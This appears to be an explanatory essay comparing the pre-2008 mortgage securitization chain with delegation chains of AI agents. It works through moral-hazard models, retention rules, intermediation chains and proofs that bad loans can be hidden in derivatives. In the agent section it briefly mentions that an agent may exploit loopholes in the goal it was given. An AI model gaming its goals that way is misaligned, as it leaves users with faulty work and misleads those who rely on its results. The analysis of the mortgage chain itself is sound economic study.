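# Mortgage securitization as a precedent for long chains of AI agents

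## The mortgage chain before 2008 and the chain of AI agents

Mortgage securitization means pooling home loans and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Until the early 1970s, American banks and savings associations mostly funded mortgages from deposits and held them until they were repaid. Under the later model, called originate-to-distribute, a lender makes loans in order to sell them. For every $100 of subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit histories) made in 2001, firms issued about $46 of securities backed by such loans, rising to $75 in 2006, according to *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008). When house prices then fell, subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers, and banks, insurers and funds that had never dealt with them bore the losses. Many economists think each sale in the chain had given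 someone less reason to check the borrower. How much securitization added to the defaults was still in dispute in 2010, when the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, wrote *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis*.

AI agents now form chains of comparable length. These agents are programs built on large language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A user's agent can hire a second agent, which may hire a third, and the company behind any of them may buy the model it uses through a middleman. This sequence is called a delegation chain. When the work is bad, the user suffers the consequences but is several steps away from whoever could have caught the fault. How closely these chains resemble the mortgage chain depends on who collects money, when they collect it, and what they know.

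### One loan, from borrower to investor

A hypothetical homeowner in California borrows $200,000 in the spring of 2006 to refinance. The loan's terms and path follow a real deal that Ashcraft and Schuermann analyze, a pool of 3,949 subprime loans worth $881 million from the lender New Century Financial. Most of the pool consisted of "2/28" loans, with a fixed interest rate for two years and a floating rate for the other 28. At 8.64%, the average starting rate for plain 2/28 loans, the borrower pays about $1,560 a month. By month 31 the payment rises by about 26% even if market rates don't change. Ashcraft and Schuermann think the lenders probably expected such borrowers to refinance again before then.

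The borrower deals with a broker, as most subprime borrowers did. Berndt, Hollifield and Sandås (2010), in *The Role of Mortgage Brokers in the Subprime Crisis*, calculated from New Century's records that brokers earned $5,300 on the average funded loan, which would be about $5,600 on this one. The borrower pays part of that as a fee, and the lender pays the rest as a "yield spread premium", which grows with the interest rate the borrower accepts. The broker is paid when the lender funds the loan and keeps the money even if the borrower later defaults.

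The broker also knows things that never reach the file. A credit score or the ratio of the loan to the house's value is hard information, which anyone can record as a number and pass on without loss. The broker's impression that the borrower's hours are about to be cut is soft information, which is difficult to record or for anyone else to verify. New Century's paperwork left room for such gaps. A borrower with "full" documentation supplied two written proofs of a year's stable income, and one with "limited" documentation generally supplied six months of bank statements. A "stated" income loan needed only a figure on the application and, for a salaried applicant, a phone call to confirm the job. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied low-documentation loans because of these gaps, and found more defaults just above a credit score of 620, where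 loans were easier to sell, than just below it.

There is some evidence that brokers' pay reflected information missing from the loan file. Berndt and colleagues found that loans with unusually high direct fees were more likely to become delinquent, after controlling for the recorded features of the loan, borrower and broker. Loans with unusually high yield spread premiums were less likely to become delinquent, but when both sources of income were combined, the loans that earned brokers higher profits were still riskier.

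New Century now decides whether to lend. Before approving a loan, it can screen the application by asking for a tax return, ordering another appraisal or calling the employer, but this screening is costly. New Century collects points and closing costs from the borrower and then sells the loan. At the price Ashcraft and Schuermann use as an illustration, $102 for every $100 of principal, this $200,000 loan sells for $204,000. Until the sale, New Century depends on a short-term "warehouse" lender, which might advance $9 for every $10 of mortgages, leaving $20,000 of this loan at New Century's own risk.

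After a lender sells a mortgage, someone else bears the loss if the borrower defaults, and they cannot see whether anyone called the borrower's employer. The lender saves money by skipping the call. Taking less care because another party bears the loss and cannot observe the care is called moral hazard. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold" (*The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the commission's final report).

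The lender keeps some responsibility for the loans it sells. It makes contractual statements about them, called representations and warranties, and must buy back any loan that breaches them. This deal had 26, including a promise that no loan in the pool was delinquent. The value of these promises depends on the lender's ability to pay for the buybacks. New Century sought bankruptcy protection in April 2007, and by that August only one loan from the pool, of $184,956, had gone back to it.

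The buyer, here the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is the sponsor, which pools the loans and arranges the sale of securities. A sponsor is supposed to examine the lender's accounts, lending guidelines and managers. It earns its income when the securities sell, from investors' fees and any premium they pay above face value. It also knows more about the loans than investors do, so it could keep the better ones and sell the rest, which is called adverse selection. A sponsor that skipped the checks could not do this, because it would not know which loans were bad.

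Goldman's subsidiary passes the loan to a trust, a legal shell that keeps the mortgages out of reach of either firm's creditors. The $200,000 loan is now about one part in 4,400 of a pool. The trust hires a servicer, Ocwen, to collect payments and foreclose where necessary, for 0.5% of the balance a year, or $1,000 on this loan. Investors get a public prospectus that shows the spread of credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and locations. It also discloses that a substantial portion of the loans are exceptions to New Century's guidelines, and that New Century made all the loans "with a view toward the resale". But a reader can't tell from these pool-wide summaries whether this borrower is one of the exceptions, or why.

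The sponsor pays two rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, to grade the securities. They feed the pool's recorded characteristics into a model, estimate the range of possible losses, and work out how large a cushion each security needs for a given grade. They inspect the lender only to a limited extent, so anything the broker left out of the file is also missing from the rating.

The cushions come from cutting the pool into tranches, slices of its payments that absorb losses in a fixed order. Surplus interest, initially 2.11% a year in this deal, takes the first losses. An unrated slice worth 1.4% of the pool takes the next, followed by a series of other slices. A slice called M-8, rated BBB, starts to lose principal when the remaining losses pass 3.90% of the pool and has nothing left at 5.15%. The triple-A slices at the top, 79% of the total, are safe until losses reach 20.65%.

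If the California borrower defaults, the loss might be $87,000, based on the 44 loans from this pool that had produced losses by August 2007. A month's surplus interest would cover that, and no bondholder would notice. Nearly 400 loans, a tenth of the pool, would have to default with losses of that size, on top of whatever the surplus had absorbed, before the owner of M-8 lost any principal. That owner therefore has almost no reason to ask about this borrower, despite having good reason to care about the average one.

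BBB slices were hard to sell, so bankers created a new buyer for them, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which bought such slices from many pools and issued its own tranches against them, most with a triple-A rating. According to *The CDO Machine*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, CDOs came to buy virtually all the BBB slices on the market. The argument for the high ratings was that the pools would not go bad together. In an example from the commission's staff, a pool has a bottom slice of 1% and a BBB slice of 4% above it. A loss of 4% wipes out the bottom slice and three-quarters of the BBB slice, and leaves everything higher untouched. A CDO made of such BBB slices can survive that loss in a few pools, but if all its pools lose 4% at once, three-quarters of its assets are gone. The losses turned out to be highly correlated. CDO managers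 earned fees on the dollar amount of assets they held, and one manager, Wing Chau, told the commission that he had relied on the ratings.

The last link in the chain is an investor, such as a pension fund, which leaves the choice of securities to an asset manager. The fund typically sets a minimum rating and judges the manager against peers. Structured securities paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, so buying them was an easy way for a manager to look good. Ashcraft and Schuermann suggest that the first managers to buy had probably done their own checking, and that later ones copied the purchases without doing the work. On this account, checking weakened first at the investors' end of the chain. Once managers stopped checking, sponsors had less reason to check lenders, and lenders had less reason to check borrowers.

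### One purchase, from user to model

The second chain, of AI agents, begins when a user asks an assistant agent to book a $3,000 trip to a conference. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) includes travel among its examples and calls the user the "principal", the party on whose behalf the others act. The prices and the mishap below are made up because there is no standard contract to copy.

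The user pays for her assistant by subscription, and it has information about her calendar and her bad knee. It writes a task description and sends it to a travel company's orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents. For a fee per trip, the orchestrator hires a specialist agent to book the hotel. A third company runs the specialist and charges per booking. That company has no model of its own and buys access through a relay, a service that resells access to another company's model and bills by the token, a fragment of text. Gabison and Xian note that firms selling agents largely get their models from outside. The relay's operator knows which model it is supplying, but the specialist's operator sees only the text that comes back.

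Now the specialist books a non-refundable room for the wrong week, a long walk from the venue. Checking the dates would have cost a few cents' worth of tokens. The operator saves those cents on every booking by skipping the check, and the orchestrator receives a confirmation number that looks the same either way, so the conditions for moral hazard exist. If the relay fills orders for an expensive model with a worse one, it exploits its private knowledge of quality, much as a sponsor could.

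None of this requires an agent with bad intentions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, says that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though an agent may exploit loopholes in the goal it was given. The companies that run the agents can still have an incentive to economize. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about the length of the chain. As a task moves from A to B to C, each agent may act as an "unthinking router", and a small misunderstanding at the top spreads. The knee is soft information, and it was lost by the second handover. The chain loses some of the user's reasons on the way down and some of the signs of care on the way back.

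They also describe existing systems as mostly hard-coded and tightly constrained, and say the open market in which agents bid for one another's tasks has yet to be built. So a trip that crosses four companies shows the chain in its fuller form, while many working systems keep several of the links inside one firm.

| | Mortgage chain | Chain of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The investor who bought the risk | The user who ordered the work |
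| Who can check most cheaply | Broker and lender | The agent doing the task and its operator |
| What moves between links | Scores, ratios, ratings | A task description down, a result back |
| What drops out | The broker's doubts | The user's reasons, and which checks took place |
| When middlemen collect | At funding or sale; fund managers and servicers yearly or monthly | By subscription, task or token |
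| When a fault shows | Over months or years | From seconds to years, depending on the task |

### Selling forward and hiring backward

The two chains run in opposite directions. In the mortgage chain, a lender creates a risk and sells it, and each holder resells it until it reaches the party who will bear it. The chain of AI agents starts with the user, who bears the risk throughout. She hires an agent, which hires another, and so on.

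This changes the order of events, because the user makes her contract before the work exists. An investor buys after the lender has checked the borrower or failed to, and must price a finished product whose quality is hidden. The user can in principle ask for evidence, hold back payment or go elsewhere next time, and these powers help her a good deal when the result is easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end of the range and open-ended research at the hard end. A user who asks for research may be in no better position than the owner of M-8.

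The direction of the chain also affects the remedies. A lender can keep a slice of the loan it sells, but a specialist agent's operator never owned the user's loss, so a contract or a law would have to put some of it on the operator. One way is to require a bond, which is money posted in advance and forfeited if the work is faulty. Hiring an agent also brings duties that buying a security does not. Gabison and Xian argue that under US law a user who chooses an agent carelessly could be liable for negligent selection if a third party is harmed, and that when the agent goes on to choose others, the more likely claim is negligent supervision.

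The contrast is imperfect because the mortgage chain also had hired links. The pension fund hired its asset manager, and the trust hired its servicer. Ocwen's position as a servicer looks a lot like a specialist agent's. Its effort was costly and hard to observe, it had reason to inflate the expenses it could reclaim, and the investors took the losses. Moody's estimated that a servicer's quality could raise or lower a pool's losses by 10%. For some purposes servicing may be a closer precedent than lending, although lending has received most of the attention.

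In both chains, several contracts separate the party who could check the loan or the work from the party who loses if it is bad, and each contract passes on only part of the information in the one before it. One open question is which of the mechanisms that weakened checking in the mortgage chain also operate when agents hire agents. Another is which of the remedies for mortgages, above all the rule that a seller must keep part of the risk, would still work when the person at risk does the hiring.

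## Models of why a lender who sells a loan checks it less

A lender that sells most of a loan still pays the full cost of checking it but gets only part of the saving. Most economic models of loan sales start from this mismatch, which comes down to one condition. Let s be the share of any loss that the lender bears, d the fall in the chance of default that checking brings about, L the loss when a borrower defaults, and c the cost of the check. The lender checks only if

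s × d × L ≥ c.

### A loan of 100 and a check costing 0.5

Suppose a lender makes loans of 100 each. If it doesn't check applicants, 10% of the loans default, and each default causes a loss of 40. Checking costs 0.5 per loan and cuts the default rate to 7%. The expected loss per loan falls from 4.0 to 2.8, so the check saves 1.2, which is 0.7 more than it costs. A lender that keeps its loans will check. But if the lender sells the whole loan and nobody else can see whether it checked, the price can't depend on the check, and the lender is 0.5 better off skipping it. The lender gains from checking only if it keeps more than about 42% of each loan (0.5 divided by 1.2).

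This share depends heavily on the check's cost relative to what it saves. In the hotel booking made through a chain of AI agents, suppose a five-cent check of the dates cuts the chance of wasting a $900 room from 2% to 1%. The check saves $9 on average, so an operator that bore even 1% of the loss would save nine cents and would run the check.

Lenders may stop checking even when investors aren't fooled. Investors who understand the lender's position assume that it skipped the check and pay 96 for the loan, leaving interest aside, when they would have paid 97.2 for a checked one. The lender loses 1.2 on the price and saves 0.5 on the check, so it is 0.7 worse off than if it could prove it had checked. It therefore has a reason to keep part of the loan even if no law requires it. Investors lose money on average only if they overestimate the checking or underestimate the risk, and most of these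 models assume that they do neither.

Whether a retained stake leads the lender to check depends on the stake's form. With vertical retention, the lender keeps an equal share of every slice of the pool. A 5% vertical share, the size US law later adopted, saves the lender 0.06 per loan when it checks, about an eighth of what the check costs. With horizontal retention, the lender keeps the slice that takes the first losses. Suppose it pools many of these loans and keeps a slice of 5 for every 100 lent. Losses are 4.0 without checks and 2.8 with them. Both are less than 5, so the lender bears all the losses either way. Checking then saves it 1.2, more than the check costs, so it checks.

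This works only when loans are pooled. On a single loan, a default causes a loss of 40 and the slice absorbs only 5 of it, so cutting the chance of default by three percentage points saves the lender just 0.15.

The first-loss slice also stops giving the lender a reason to check when losses are high enough. If defaults run at 20% without checks and 17% with them, losses are 8.0 and 6.8 respectively. Either loss wipes out the slice, so checking saves the lender nothing, even though it reduces total losses by 1.2.

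| What the lender keeps | Its saving per loan if checks cut defaults from 10% to 7% | Its saving per loan if checks cut defaults from 20% to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loan | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| About 42% of every slice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% of every slice | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A first-loss slice of 5 | 1.20 | 0 |

The lender has to decide whether to check before it knows which case applies. If it thinks the bad case has probability q, checking saves it 1.2 × (1 − q) on average on the first-loss slice, which covers the cost of the check as long as q is below about 58%. A lender therefore still has reason to check if it only fears a slump, but not if it already expects its pool to lose more than 5.

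### Why banks sell loans anyway

*Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital* (Pennacchi, 1988) explains why banks sell loans even if keeping them would solve the moral hazard problem. A bank that funds a loan itself has to hold the reserves and capital its regulators require, while competing with other banks for deposits and shareholders, so selling the loan can be cheaper. Moral hazard limits how much of the loan the bank can sell.

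Gorton and Pennacchi (1990), in *Banks and Loan Sales*, added the possibility that a bank quietly promises to make good the buyer's losses. US regulators did not let a bank give an open guarantee on a loan and also remove it from its balance sheet, but banks did sometimes buy loans back. In the model, a bank sells a fraction b of a loan and guarantees a fraction g of the sold part against default. The guarantee is worth something only if the bank is still solvent when the loan falls due, which has probability p. The bank's effective share of the risk is therefore

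(1 − b) + b × g × p.

Suppose the lender in the example sells 80% of each loan and guarantees half of what it sells. If it has a 90% chance of staying solvent, its effective share is 56% and it checks the loans. If the chance is 50%, its share falls to 40% and the lender doesn't check. New Century's buyback promises were narrower than a guarantee against default, but they also depended on its solvency.

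Gorton and Pennacchi tested the model on 872 sales of business loans by one large bank in 1987 and 1988. They found no significant evidence of hidden guarantees. The bank tended to sell a smaller fraction of the loans on which buyers demanded a higher yield, as the model predicts if those loans need more watching, though the relationship was only weakly significant. The bank sold an average of 76% of each loan and kept nothing in 512 of the 872 sales.

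Something other than a retained share must have reassured the buyers of those 512 loans. Gorton and Pennacchi suggest that buyers, most of them banks, could verify whether the seller was checking borrowers, because computers had made information cheap to gather and send. If a buyer can observe the checking, the contract can require it, and the seller doesn't need to retain a share. Their test of this idea was too imprecise to settle it. The loans also ran for only four weeks on average, which left little time for a borrower's condition to change. A pension fund buying a slice of 30-year mortgages was much less able to verify the seller's checking and was exposed to changes in borrowers' condition for much longer.

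### Why a monitor needs capital

The screening condition gives the size of the stake but not who can afford it. *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) addresses this problem for firms that borrow to invest. An entrepreneur may neglect a project for private benefit, and a monitor can prevent the worst of this neglect at a cost c that nobody else can verify. The monitor does so only if it earns at least c/Δp more when the project succeeds than when it fails, where Δp is how much the entrepreneur's diligence raises the chance of success. In the loan example, this minimum is 0.5/0.03, or about 16.7, which is 42% of the 40 lost in a default, so this is the screening condition in another form.

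All parties have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they put in. The harshest penalty for failure is to pay the monitor nothing, so the incentive has to come from a reward for success. With a 93% chance of repayment, a reward of 16.7 is worth 15.5 on average, for work that costs 0.5. Because the role is so profitable, monitors compete for it by putting their own money into the project. In the example, with interest at zero, a monitor could put in up to 15 per loan before it would do better elsewhere. When monitors as a group lose capital, total investment falls, and the firms with the least money of their own lose their funding first.

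Holmstrom and Tirole stress that a monitor has a motive to check because its return depends on how the project turns out, not because it has put money in. A lender could put up a large sum and still have no reason to check the loan if it got the same amount back whatever happened.

Monitors need capital in Holmstrom and Tirole's model because it assumes that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together. Holmstrom and Tirole call this assumption unrealistic, but note that without some correlation monitors would not need any capital. The results of many independent projects show fairly clearly whether the monitor was watching them, much as average losses of 2.8 or 4.0 show whether the lender in the example checked its loans. Mortgages lie between the extremes, because defaults depend on individual borrowers in ordinary years and much more on house prices in a slump.

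### Keeping a share to prove quality

Keeping a stake can also show investors that a project is good, even when there is no effort to encourage. Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, considered an entrepreneur who knows what her project is worth and wants to sell part of it to investors who don't. Anyone can claim to have a good project, so the investors look at the share she keeps. She dislikes risk and would rather spread her wealth across the market, so she will keep a large share only if the project is good enough.

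In the version they solve in full, investors can infer the project's value exactly from the share. If the project costs 100, interest is zero and the returns are unrelated to the rest of the market, an owner who keeps a share α signals a value of

100 + k × [−ln(1 − α) − α],

where k is her aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the project's return. With k at 10, keeping 20% signals a value of 100.2, keeping half signals 101.9, and keeping 80% signals 108.1.

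An owner whose project is worth 100 could keep half of it and sell the other half as if the project were worth 101.9. She would gain 0.97 on the half she sold, but the risk on the half she kept would cost her the equivalent of 1.25, so she would lose money by bluffing. An honest owner who keeps half of a project worth 101.9 bears the same 1.25 cost, about two-thirds of the 1.9 she makes on the project.

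Nobody in this model can improve a project by working harder, so the retained share only helps buyers tell good projects from bad ones. Buyers would learn nothing from a share that every seller had to keep by law, and only the amount above the legal minimum could serve as a signal. Buyers also have to be able to see the share and trust that the seller hasn't quietly passed the risk on.

Leland and Pyle extend the argument to firms that gather information about borrowers. Such a firm could sell its findings, but customers might pass them on and would struggle to tell careful research from careless. The price would then reflect average quality, and careful firms would lose money and leave the market. A firm can avoid both problems by buying the assets it has researched and holding them, as a bank does. Rating agencies in the mortgage chain sold their opinions without taking a stake in the securities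 they graded, so this argument applies fairly strongly to them.

### Paying the lender later

Keeping a share of the loans can tie up a lender's money for as long as the mortgages last. Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2009), in *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, looked for the cheapest way to get a lender to check loans when investors can see only which loans default and when. The lender in their model is more impatient for money than the investors are, so delaying its payment is costly. But paying it in full on the first day, regardless of later defaults, would give it no reason to check.

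The best contract turns out to be simple. Investors take the whole pool immediately. The lender receives one payment after a waiting period if no loan has defaulted by then, and nothing if even one has. Where the lender needs cash to make the loans in the first place, investors advance that sum on the first day and delay only the rest. For a pool of N loans, the waiting period in years is

ln[(profit + cost of checking) / profit] / [N × (default rate without checks − default rate with checks)],

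where profit is what the lender clears after paying for the checks.

For example, a pool might hold 100 loans that default at 1% a year if the lender checks them and 1.5% if it doesn't. Checking the pool costs $50,000, and the lender is meant to earn $100,000 after that cost. The wait before the lender is paid is then 0.81 years, or about ten months. A lender that checks has a 44% chance of getting through the wait without a default, and one that doesn't has a 30% chance. Ignoring interest, the payment has to be $337,500. On average, the lender that checks receives $150,000, which leaves $100,000 after the cost of checking. The lender that doesn't check also averages $100,000, so the payment is just large enough to make checking worthwhile.

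Pooling shortens the lender's wait for payment because a first default comes sooner in a large pool, and sooner still if the lender was careless. For parameters that Hartman-Glaser and colleagues consider reasonable, the wait for a pool is about one year. If the lender sold the same loans one at a time on equivalent terms, it would wait 81 years for each payment.

Hartman-Glaser and colleagues also compared this contract with ordinary retention. Having the lender keep an equal share of the pool worked badly, and in some cases no equal share could both motivate the lender and leave investors a profit. A first-loss slice worked much better. In their 2009 draft, they emphasized the gains from delayed payment over both forms of retention, but in the published article (2012) they concluded that a first-loss slice comes close to the best contract. They also warned in the draft that a rule requiring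 lenders to keep part of the first-loss slice should not make them hold it for long.

That warning depends on how soon bad loans default. The model assumes that a loan's default rate stays the same throughout its life. But payments on New Century's 2/28 loans were due to jump after two years, so a lender paid after ten months would have had little reason to check whether the borrower could afford the increase. The model also assumes that defaults are independent of one another once the lender has decided whether to check. In a local slump, many loans could default together, and a careful lender could lose its entire payment through bad luck. The model's lender is indifferent to risk and accepts that gamble at fair odds, but a real lender would probably want extra pay for it.

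### When checking makes a loan harder to sell

In the models so far, more checking is an improvement whenever it saves more than it costs. *The Downside of Asset Screening for Market Liquidity* (Vanasco, 2017) identifies another drawback. A lender that checks its loans ends up with better loans, but it also learns things about them that buyers don't know, which makes buyers wary of trading with it.

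Suppose a lender checks its loans of 100 each and learns which half will lose 2.8 on average and which half 5.2. Buyers can't tell them apart, and the average loan is worth 96. At that price, a lender that gains less than 1.2 per loan from having cash now will keep the good loans and offer only the bad ones. Buyers realize this and pay only 94.8. The lender then keeps the good loans, though it would rather have sold them at a fair price. If it had never learned which loans were good, it could have sold them all at 96.

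This is adverse selection, and it conflicts with the cure for moral hazard. In Vanasco's model, the best arrangement still makes the lender keep a costly share, because otherwise it wouldn't check at all. Without such an arrangement, a market can end up with too little checking or too much. If there is too much, the loans are good but inefficiently hard to sell. The problem arises only if the lender can't prove what it has learned, since it could hand over hard information, such as a verified income figure, with the loan. The checks most likely to hinder a sale are therefore the ones that yield soft information, which are also the hardest to replace.

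### The case for a longer chain

Adding middlemen can also make trades possible that would otherwise fail, as Glode and Opp (2016) showed in *Asymmetric Information and Intermediation Chains*. In their example, a seller owns an asset worth c to her and between 1 and 2 to a buyer, with every value in that range equally likely. The buyer knows his value, but the seller doesn't. She names one price, which he can take or leave.

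If c is 0.4, trade is always worthwhile, since the buyer values the asset at 1 or more. But the seller does best by asking 1.2, and the buyer refuses that price a fifth of the time. Suppose a middleman now stands between them and knows only whether the buyer's value is above or below 1.5. His best price to the buyer is 1 if the value is below 1.5 and 1.5 if it is above, and the buyer accepts in both cases. The seller, dealing only with the middleman, can ask 1 and always sell, or ask 1.5 and sell half the time. She does slightly better by asking 1, so the asset always reaches the buyer.

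A chain of middlemen helps because each trader knows only a little less than the next. Raising the price would then drive away many buyers at once, so it is unattractive. Without a middleman, trade is certain to succeed only if the asset is worth nothing to the seller (c = 0). With one middleman, it is certain to succeed for any c up to 0.5, and with two suitably informed middlemen, for any c up to about 0.67. *On the efficiency of long intermediation chains* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2019) generalizes the result. Apart from special cases, a long enough chain can bring about all the worthwhile trades whenever some workable set of trading rules can.

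The seller may be worse off using the middleman. When c is 0.4, she earns 1.04 on average by dealing directly and only 1 through him, even though the total gains from trade are higher with him. Glode and Opp point out that she would go around him if she could, so the higher total gains depend on her being unable to reach the buyer directly or on someone paying her to use the chain.

Evidence from bond markets partly supports this. Glode and Opp cite research showing that municipal bonds with low ratings or none, where traders' knowledge probably differs most, tend to pass through longer chains of dealers. In corporate bonds, An, Song and Zhang (2016), in *Reducible Intermediation Chains*, attributed three-quarters of chains to the difficulty of finding a buyer and one-quarter to dealers seeking a cut. Layers may have other uses too. In He and Li's model of lending through several layers of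 funds, *Intermediation via Credit Chains*, the layers can shield a borrower's project from temporary bad news.

All of this is consistent with the screening condition, because the asset in Glode and Opp's model already exists and its quality is fixed. They use "screening" to mean setting a price that drives some buyers away. Their middlemen make trade more likely but can't improve the asset, whereas a mortgage lender decides how good the loan will be before anyone trades it. More middlemen might well help a mortgage security reach the investor who values it most, but a lender that had kept 5% of every slice would still save only 0.06 by making a check that cost 0.5.

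## Proofs that bad loans can be hidden in layered securities

Pooling loans and selling only the safest tranche should protect buyers who know less than the seller, because a few bad loans in a large pool rarely cause enough losses to reach that tranche. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that, with a single pool, this nearly removes the discount that suspicious buyers would otherwise demand. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first version presented in 2010) considers a bank that sells thousands of such securities and chooses which loans go into each. The bank can concentrate its bad loans in a few of the securities, and finding those securities may take more computing power than any buyer has, even if buyers can see where every loan went.

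### An honest portfolio and a rigged one

The model sorts loans into classes, such as subprime loans from one state. In a good class, each loan independently defaults with a probability of one-half, an unrealistic figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. In a bad class, every loan defaults. The seller knows which classes are bad (the "lemons"), while buyers know only roughly how many to expect. Each derivative is a security tied to a pool of loans from different classes, and it pays a fixed sum unless too many of those loans default.

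Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 100 loans, and each loan pays $1,000 or nothing. The seller divides the 100,000 loans into 1,000 derivatives of 100 loans each. A derivative pays $35,000 if no more than 65 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. If there are no lemons, the average derivative has 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of 5, and about one derivative in 1,000 pays nothing.

If 50 of the classes are lemons and the seller assigns loans to derivatives at random, each derivative gets about five lemons, and about four of the 1,000 derivatives fail. The seller could instead put 40 lemons into each of 125 derivatives and none into the rest. Each rigged derivative then has 70 defaults on average and an 88% chance of failing, so about 110 derivatives fail, even though the loans are the same.

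Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as the expected payout with no lemons minus the expected payout when the lemons are placed where they hurt buyers most. The rigged arrangement here is close to that worst case and costs buyers about $3.8 million of a possible $35 million payout. The table compares this with the loss from a random deal.

| What buyers get | Loss if lemons fall at random | Loss if 125 derivatives hold all the lemons |
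|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Derivatives that pay all or nothing | About $120,000 | About $3.8 million |
| Tranches that lose $1,000 for each default above 65 | About $7,000 | About $650,000 |

If a deal isn't rigged, buyers avoid most of the damage from bad loans. With all-or-nothing derivatives, rigging makes buyers lose more than if they had bought the loans directly, because one extra default can wipe out $35,000. An ordinary tranche loses at most $1,000 per default, so rigging can't raise the loss above $2.5 million.

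A second layer makes the problem worse. Suppose a CDO-squared, a CDO built from other CDOs, pays out only if fewer than 57 of the 1,000 all-or-nothing derivatives fail. By rigging how the loans are distributed, the seller can turn a security that would almost certainly pay into one that will almost certainly fail.

Suppose N classes of loans, of which n are expected to be lemons, are packaged into M derivatives with D loans in each. For all-or-nothing derivatives in general, Arora and colleagues found that the lemon cost is about n × N/(M√D) in an honest portfolio and n × √(N/M) in a rigged one, ignoring constants and smaller terms. With four times as many classes as derivatives and 100 loans in each derivative, the cost is 0.4n in the honest portfolio and 2n in the rigged one, compared with n for buying the loans directly.

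### Why a buyer may not find the lemons

A buyer can look for rigging by drawing the classes as points on one side of a page and the derivatives as points on the other, with a line wherever a derivative holds a loan from a class. Assigning the loans at random spreads the lines evenly. In the rigged portfolio, 5,000 lines join the 50 lemon classes to the 125 rigged derivatives, compared with about 625 expected by chance. Computer scientists call such a cluster a planted dense subgraph.

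A buyer with unlimited time could check all of the about 10^85 possible sets of 50 classes. Arora and colleagues proved that, over a wide range of sizes, a random deal almost never contains a cluster this suspicious, so an exhaustive search would clear an honest seller.

In this small example the buyer could expose the seller by comparing every pair of derivatives, because two honest ones share about 10 classes and two rigged ones share about 36. Lemons are easier to hide in larger portfolios. The number of defaults in a pool of D loans typically varies by about √D/2, so the seller needs only a few times √D lemons to push it over the limit, or about 30 in a pool of 100 but only 300 in a pool of 10,000. When there are also far more classes than loans in each derivative, two derivatives seldom share a class, and the buyer learns little from comparing pairs. Arora and colleagues also considered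 more sophisticated tests and identified a range of sizes in which every test they knew of fails.

The theorem assumes that, in this range, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the portfolio's size) can distinguish random portfolios from rigged ones. If that is true, buyers with realistic computing power can't avoid the larger lemon cost. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but the assumption is unproved, and proving it would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

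Honest sellers lose too, because buyers who can't rule out rigging have to price every portfolio as if it might be rigged. In one illustration, a seller values loans it keeps at 90% of their worth in cash, and a tenth of its classes are lemons. This seller loses 9% of the value of a lemon-free portfolio if it sells nothing, and 6.2% if it sells the loans directly. If it sells many derivatives, it loses 2.3% when buyers can check for rigging and 8.5% when they can't. The seller can't easily reassure buyers with a certificate, because computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a graph has no dense subgraph.

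### When the losses are known

Defaults give buyers more information. In the example, they would see 110 failed derivatives and 50 classes in which every loan had defaulted, and they could easily work out what the seller had done.

The seller is less likely to be caught if lemons are harder to distinguish from good classes. Arora and colleagues suppose that default rates range from 20% to 80% among good classes and from 50% to 80% among lemons. Lemons are still worse on average, at 65% compared with 50%, but half of the good classes have rates within the lemons' range. The payout limit also has to be tight enough that many honest derivatives fail. Otherwise, failure would reveal which derivatives were rigged.

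Under these conditions, and with a related hardness assumption, they proved that buyers can't find the rigged derivatives even after the defaults. Buyers may still be able to tell that rigging took place, because in the version of the model used for the proof, an unusual number of lines can show that somebody added a cluster without showing where it is. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes a similar gap between detecting a planted dense subgraph and locating it.

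A contract could fine the seller if anyone found a dense cluster. But a seller working under many other constraints might create one unknowingly, and a buyer could then search for clusters just to collect the fine. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could supply the random numbers for the deal instead.

### Fixing the pattern in advance

In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, first presented in 2011, Zuckerman (2019) proposed a different remedy. Checking whether an arbitrary graph has a dense cluster may be hard, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require sellers to use one of these graphs, or a seller could adopt one to attract buyers. The seller would still choose which asset goes at which point, and buyers would only have to check that the seller had used the specified graph.

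Zuckerman uses expander graphs, in which any small group of assets connects to many different derivatives. If each asset belongs to d derivatives, any group of ℓ assets, up to some maximum size, must together connect to at least (d − Δ) × ℓ different derivatives, where Δ is small compared with d. Most of the derivatives that contain a lemon then contain exactly one, wherever the seller puts the lemons. By moving lemons around, the seller can change the total value of a tranche across all the derivatives by at most 2Δ/d of the simplest upper bound, which counts every lemon's full effect in every derivative that holds it. If d is 100 and Δ is 5, the change is at most 10% of that bound.

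This removes only part of the lemon cost. Zuckerman divides that cost into an unavoidable part, which buyers bear even when lemons are placed at random, and a part caused by the seller's dishonest placement. In the worked example, the unavoidable part is about $120,000 and the part due to dishonest placement is about $3.7 million. If every loan were a lemon, placement would make no difference and buyers would still lose everything.

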